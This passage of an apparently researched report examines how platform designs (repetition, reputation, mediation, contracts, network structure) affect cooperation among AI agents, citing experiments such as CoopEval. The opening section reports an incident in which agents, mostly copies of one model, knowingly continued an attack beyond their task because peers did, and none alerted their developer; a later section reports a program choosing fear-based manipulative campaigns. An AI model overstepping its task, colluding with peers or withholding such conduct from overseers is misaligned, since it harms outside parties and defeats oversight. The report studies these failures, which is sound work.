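About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of one internal research model, and a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. They also had a common goal. The record doesn't separate the effects of these three factors on their cooperation.

The lack of reported sanctions is weak evidence that there were none. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material and had little time to study the results of a search for team structures. They also warn that these agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

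The group's rules sometimes protected outsiders. One agent asked the board for consent to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. Far more often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents had made the board an authority on what was acceptable, but the people affected had no say in it. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Penalties for ignoring a HOLD would probably have made the attack better organised. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face revoked the remaining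 agents' access the next day.

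## Rules and networks a designer can choose

The operator of a marketplace for AI agents usually can't change the goals of its customers' agents, but it can decide whom they meet, what they learn about one another and which agreements the platform will carry out.

Recent models seem to need that kind of help to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to earn as many points as they could and had them play each of four social dilemmas once. Five of the six defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. But most of the new models that Huynh and colleagues tested kept contributing to a shared target over ten rounds, so new models don't always defect.

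### One exchange under four arrangements

Two agents with different owners are about to exchange data. Each can first check its data for errors, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If neither checks, each gets 1. If both check, each gets 2. If only one checks, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. These are the payoffs of CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent's payoff is 1 higher if it skips the check, whatever the other does.

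Under repetition, the same two agents meet again and remember what happened. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one. An agent that skips the check gains 1 now. If its partner then stops checking for good, the agent loses 1 in each later round, or 4 on average.

Under reputation, agents change partners every round but can see how a new partner treated others. The arithmetic is the same if every later partner reads the record and refuses to check a known cheat's data. But the refusal goes on record too, and other agents can't tell whether it was punishment or cheating unless they know what the punished agent had done. CoopEval therefore had two versions of reputation. Reputation− showed only the partner's own past rounds, while Reputation+ also showed the past rounds of the partner's former partners and of those agents' partners.

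Under mediation, an agent may hand its decision to a third party whose rule is public. In this example, the mediator checks the data for both agents if both delegate, but if only one does, it skips the check for that agent. If its partner delegates, an agent earns 2 by delegating too and 1 by deciding for itself to skip the check. If its partner doesn't delegate, the agent earns the same by delegating as by skipping the check.

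Under contracting, the agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose an agent that skips the check pays 2 to a partner that does it. Skipping then earns 3 − 2 = 1 when the partner checks, and checking earns 0 + 2 = 2 when the partner skips, so checking is better whatever the partner does.

The table shows what an agent earns when its partner cooperates, which under mediation means delegating.

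| Arrangement | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Repetition or reputation, expected total | 10 | 7 |
| Mediation | 2 | 1 |
| Contract | 2 | 1 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that this holds more generally. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If every player in a game prefers some other outcome to a Nash equilibrium, each arrangement gives self-interested players a stable way to reach that outcome, without threats that nobody would want to carry out. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. For reputation, the full result covers only Reputation+. With the shorter records, the threats that sustain cooperation may not be credible. Universal defection also remains stable under all four arrangements, so the theorem does not guarantee that agents will cooperate.

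Talk is not among the four because an unenforced promise doesn't change what an agent earns by skipping the check. In the Hierarchical Game, the Grok agents that cooperated after talking played 20 rounds together, so talk may have helped them settle on one of several stable outcomes.

### Six models under each arrangement

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a rule and a vote selected one. For repetition and reputation, agents could see the last three rounds.

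In the table, agents score 0 if they all defect and 1 if they all cooperate. The two middle columns follow from the published payoffs.

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods, three players | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | Not calculated |
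| Reputation+ | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

Adding a third player weakened everything except contracts. Unlike withholding a contribution in protest, a contract can make the free-rider alone pay.

The last column simulates users who switch to whichever model earns more. All six models began with equal shares, and over 1,000 steps those that did well against the current population became more common. With no arrangement in place, only GPT-4o sometimes cooperated, and selection removed it. When there was an arrangement, selection mostly removed models that cooperated badly. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen started as the second-best earner and finished second-worst as the population around it changed.

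This is encouraging for designers, but it assumes users can see what each model earns and are free to switch. The simulation also began with an even mixture, and since universal defection remains stable, a population that starts mostly defecting might stay that way.

One agent can also do badly even when the group's average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had free-ridden. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.64, more than the 1.5 that each player gets under full cooperation. Claude's result varied greatly between repetitions, but contracts allow a shrewd agent to take points from an accommodating one.

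### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the arrangements differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what has changed and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, guess from it what other players will do and decide how to respond. In their written reasoning, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more often than under the other arrangements.

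Their behaviour fits this explanation. In the public goods game and one other game, the models except Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds under reputation, before any agent had a record. Agents then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners whose last move was a defection. Cooperating also brought little reward, because agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

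Mediation and contracts also required only one member of a group to have a good idea, whereas under repetition and reputation each agent had to find a good strategy by itself. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval in 70% to 90% of cases. Under mediation, however, the weaker models GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator.

Contrary to the theory, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, even though an agent then has less reason to protect its record. The agents were evidently not doing the calculation the theorem relies on.

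The ranking applies only to the tested versions of the four arrangements. Mediation and contracts included a vote, while reputation had no agreed way to read a record. A platform could state which acts count as bad, or replace the history with a single figure such as Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores, and either change might alter the ranking. The experiment also assumed that contracts enforce themselves and that mediators are honest. Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card" for each arrangement, based on the documents that companies publish with their models, to record what it requires, what theory guarantees, which version researchers tested and how it failed. The card would also have to cover collusion, since a contract can enforce a cartel's agreement.

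### What a contract cannot see

A contract can attach payments only to what somebody can verify. Suppose the platform can verify whether an agent checked its data but not how carefully. A quick check costs 1 and is worth 2 to the partner, as before, while a careful one costs 2 and is worth 4. The contract gets both agents to check but leaves them with a second dilemma, because each saves 1 by checking quickly even though both would be better off if both checked carefully.

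| Agent's payoff | Partner checks carefully | Partner checks quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks carefully | 3 | 1 |
| Agent checks quickly | 4 | 2 |

Self-interested agents end up with 2 each, although each could have had 3. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, use a similar example of two firms whose agents develop software together. They prove that some loss is unavoidable if every available contract leaves situations in which the best joint outcome isn't stable among self-interested agents. The theorem follows almost directly from that condition, so its importance depends on how often the condition holds. The condition fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when large enough payments can depend on the right outcome. For instance, a penalty for errors found later might restore careful checking.

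Checking carefully lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so a prosocial agent would still do it if it valued its partner's payoff more than half as much as its own. Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, play a Prisoner's Dilemma with a hidden choice between high and low effort. The table shows how often agents reached the best joint outcome under different instructions.

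| Contract | Maximise own payoff | No instruction | Maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written but not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Enforced by software | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated about 82% of the time but often put in less effort, which the contract could not control. The scores in the last column are unsurprising because the instruction nearly states the answer. The middle column matters more to a designer because it shows that agents without an instruction did nearly as well as prosocial ones once they had any agreement, even an unenforced one. The shortfall therefore arises mainly when owners tell their agents to be selfish, which owners have a reason to do.

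Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues note that a single defecting agent can cause collapse, and it gains most when nobody else is exploiting the group. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before admitting a newcomer. An open platform can't rely on prosociality without some such check.

Agents can write poor contracts even when nothing is hidden. In a fishing game based on AgentElect, enforced contracts did not raise the total catch. Agents set limits well below what the stock could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which a limit was provably wasteful.

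### The network as a design choice

A designer can also decide who interacts with whom. The usual advice on this comes from models, and each recommendation depends on an assumption about how agents behave.

| Advice | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Give each agent a few lasting partners | Agents copy neighbours that earn more |
| Place cooperators in clusters | Agents copy successful neighbours, or cooperate when their neighbours do |
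| Put cooperative agents in the hubs | Other agents copy a hub because of its high total payoff |
| Let agents change partners | Agents can recognise defectors, are willing to leave them and can find someone better |

The *b*/*c* > *k* rule only weakly supports the first piece of advice, because there is little sign that LLM agents copy successful neighbours. CoopEval offers a better reason, which is that agents can respond to a partner they expect to meet again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models scored 0.77 with a fixed partner and at most 0.41 with changing ones. The advantage shrank when a third player joined, so the evidence favours lasting pairs more than small groups.

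If agents do copy higher earners, a designer can also place bots among them. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, calculated how many bots are needed to rescue cooperation when *b*/*c* is below *k*. When each agent has four neighbours and *b*/*c* is 3.5, bots that cooperate only with cooperators need to fill about 5% of the positions. Bots that do nothing need to fill about 17%, and they help partly by leaving the other agents with fewer neighbours. Cooperation was highest when bots filled 40% to 50% of the network, and adding more bots beyond that kept cooperators apart.

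In experiments with people, clustering has had mixed effects on cooperation. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed groups of 24 people in five networks, ranging from separate cliques to random ties, and found no significant difference in contributions. Among people who cooperate when their neighbours do, a tight cluster can reinforce defection as well as cooperation.

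Recommending that people make or break ties worked better in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. The participants, in groups of 16, could refuse the recommendations.

| Recommendations | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Random | 57.0% |
| Cluster the cooperators | 61.2% |
| From a program trained on simulated groups | 77.7% |

The trained program linked cooperators to one another and moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. Defectors there never earned less on average than cooperators did, so agents that copy high earners would have had no reason to start cooperating. The method depends on defectors becoming more cooperative when surrounded by cooperators, and nobody has shown that LLM agents do.

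### Freedom to change partners

Letting people choose their partners has the strongest experimental support. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their ties often. Participants dropped defectors and formed new ties with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. Choosing a location is not enough, since Antonioni and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from letting people move around a grid.

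*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013), an experiment with 1,529 people, found that cooperation was highest when social ties changed at an intermediate rate. When ties changed too slowly, people kept many of them, even to defectors. *Know Thy Neighbor* adds that cooperation can suffer when people have to pay for information about partners. Platforms can supply that information or help people choose partners. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), simple bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%.

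*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) examines when partner choice helps artificial agents that learn from their own rewards to cooperate. Under its main rule, two agents stay together only if both cooperated. This rule makes the population more cooperative if the benefit of cooperation is large enough and the agents already differ enough in how often they cooperate. If all agents are alike, a new partner is just as likely to defect as the old one. A platform on which most agents are copies of one model may therefore gain little from partner choice.

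Russell and colleagues also proved that pairs that always stay together end up defecting, but their agents learn only how often to cooperate overall and can't respond to a partner's last move. CoopEval's agents could, so the proof need not contradict the case for lasting partners.

Evidence from language models is thin. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let groups of eight agents, built on small open models, add and drop ties over 16 rounds. In mixed groups, agents running on Phi3 cooperated only 28% to 37% of the time. But the best-connected groups went from 6.25 ties per agent to 6.5 out of a possible 7, so the others can't have excluded these agents much. The study had no comparison with fixed ties, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't assume agents will use their freedom to leave uncooperative partners.

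### When the benefits reach everyone

Critics object that these measures do not help with a good that everyone shares, because a defector anywhere in the network gains as much from a stable climate or a full electricity reserve as a cooperator does.

The strength of the objection depends on how far the benefits spread. Suppose each agent has four neighbours, and a cooperator gives up 1 per neighbour to provide each with a benefit of 6, which satisfies *b*/*c* > *k*. Cooperation keeps its advantage if a quarter of every benefit spreads over the whole population, because each neighbour still receives 4.5, but loses it if half spreads and each neighbour receives only 3. The part that reaches everyone raises all payoffs equally, so it can't help cooperators out-earn the defectors next to them.

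Network structure still has an effect in group games, though a weaker one, in models such as Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc's, where the benefits stay inside small overlapping groups. Defenders of network design cite this effect, but it does little to support their case when everybody belongs to a single group.

A designer can still keep the sanctions local in that case. Agents that draw on one reserve may also trade in pairs, and a platform could show each agent how much a potential partner has taken. Refusing to trade with heavy users would then protect the reserve. But this brings back the second-order free-rider problem and the need to agree on what counts as a violation.

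### Steering a network through its hubs

Hubs, the best-connected agents in a network, are tempting to a designer because a few of them can influence many others. Qiu's results suggested that their personalities matter. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated more direct control, in which a language model proposes messages to make a network more cooperative.

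The network had 80 agents and a few large hubs. Every ten steps, Llama 3.3 70B read a summary of the population and proposed a campaign with a theme, an intensity and a target group. The researchers added five alternatives, many of them deliberately manipulative, and a program selected one of the six. In the unconstrained version, the program chose the campaign that was expected to raise cooperation the most. A version with a simple filter rejected campaigns that used fear, exaggeration, misleading claims or very high intensity. The full system also favoured gentler campaigns and weakened the chosen campaign's effect on the agents.

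| | Unconstrained | Simple filter | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity of information | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness between hubs and others | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| All four multiplied | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

The unconstrained program selected a fear campaign aimed at the hubs all ten times. Cooperation was about 10 percentage points higher than with the full system, and autonomy was about 12 points lower. The fear came from manipulative proposals that the researchers had added, which the program selected over the language model's own. The language model's proposals consistently used moral themes and factual claims.

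The loss of autonomy also follows partly from how the autonomy score is defined. The 80 agents are formulas, not language models. Each agent's chance of cooperating rises with its exposure to messages multiplied by its susceptibility, and the autonomy score falls with the average of that same product. More persuasion therefore necessarily lowers the score, and the researchers chose by how much. Without the autonomy score, the full system's lead in the combined measure shrinks from 15% to about 1%.

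The simulation is better evidence about the selection rule. A program that ranked options only by the expected rise in cooperation chose the most manipulative one every time it was available, and a short list of forbidden methods was enough to prevent this.
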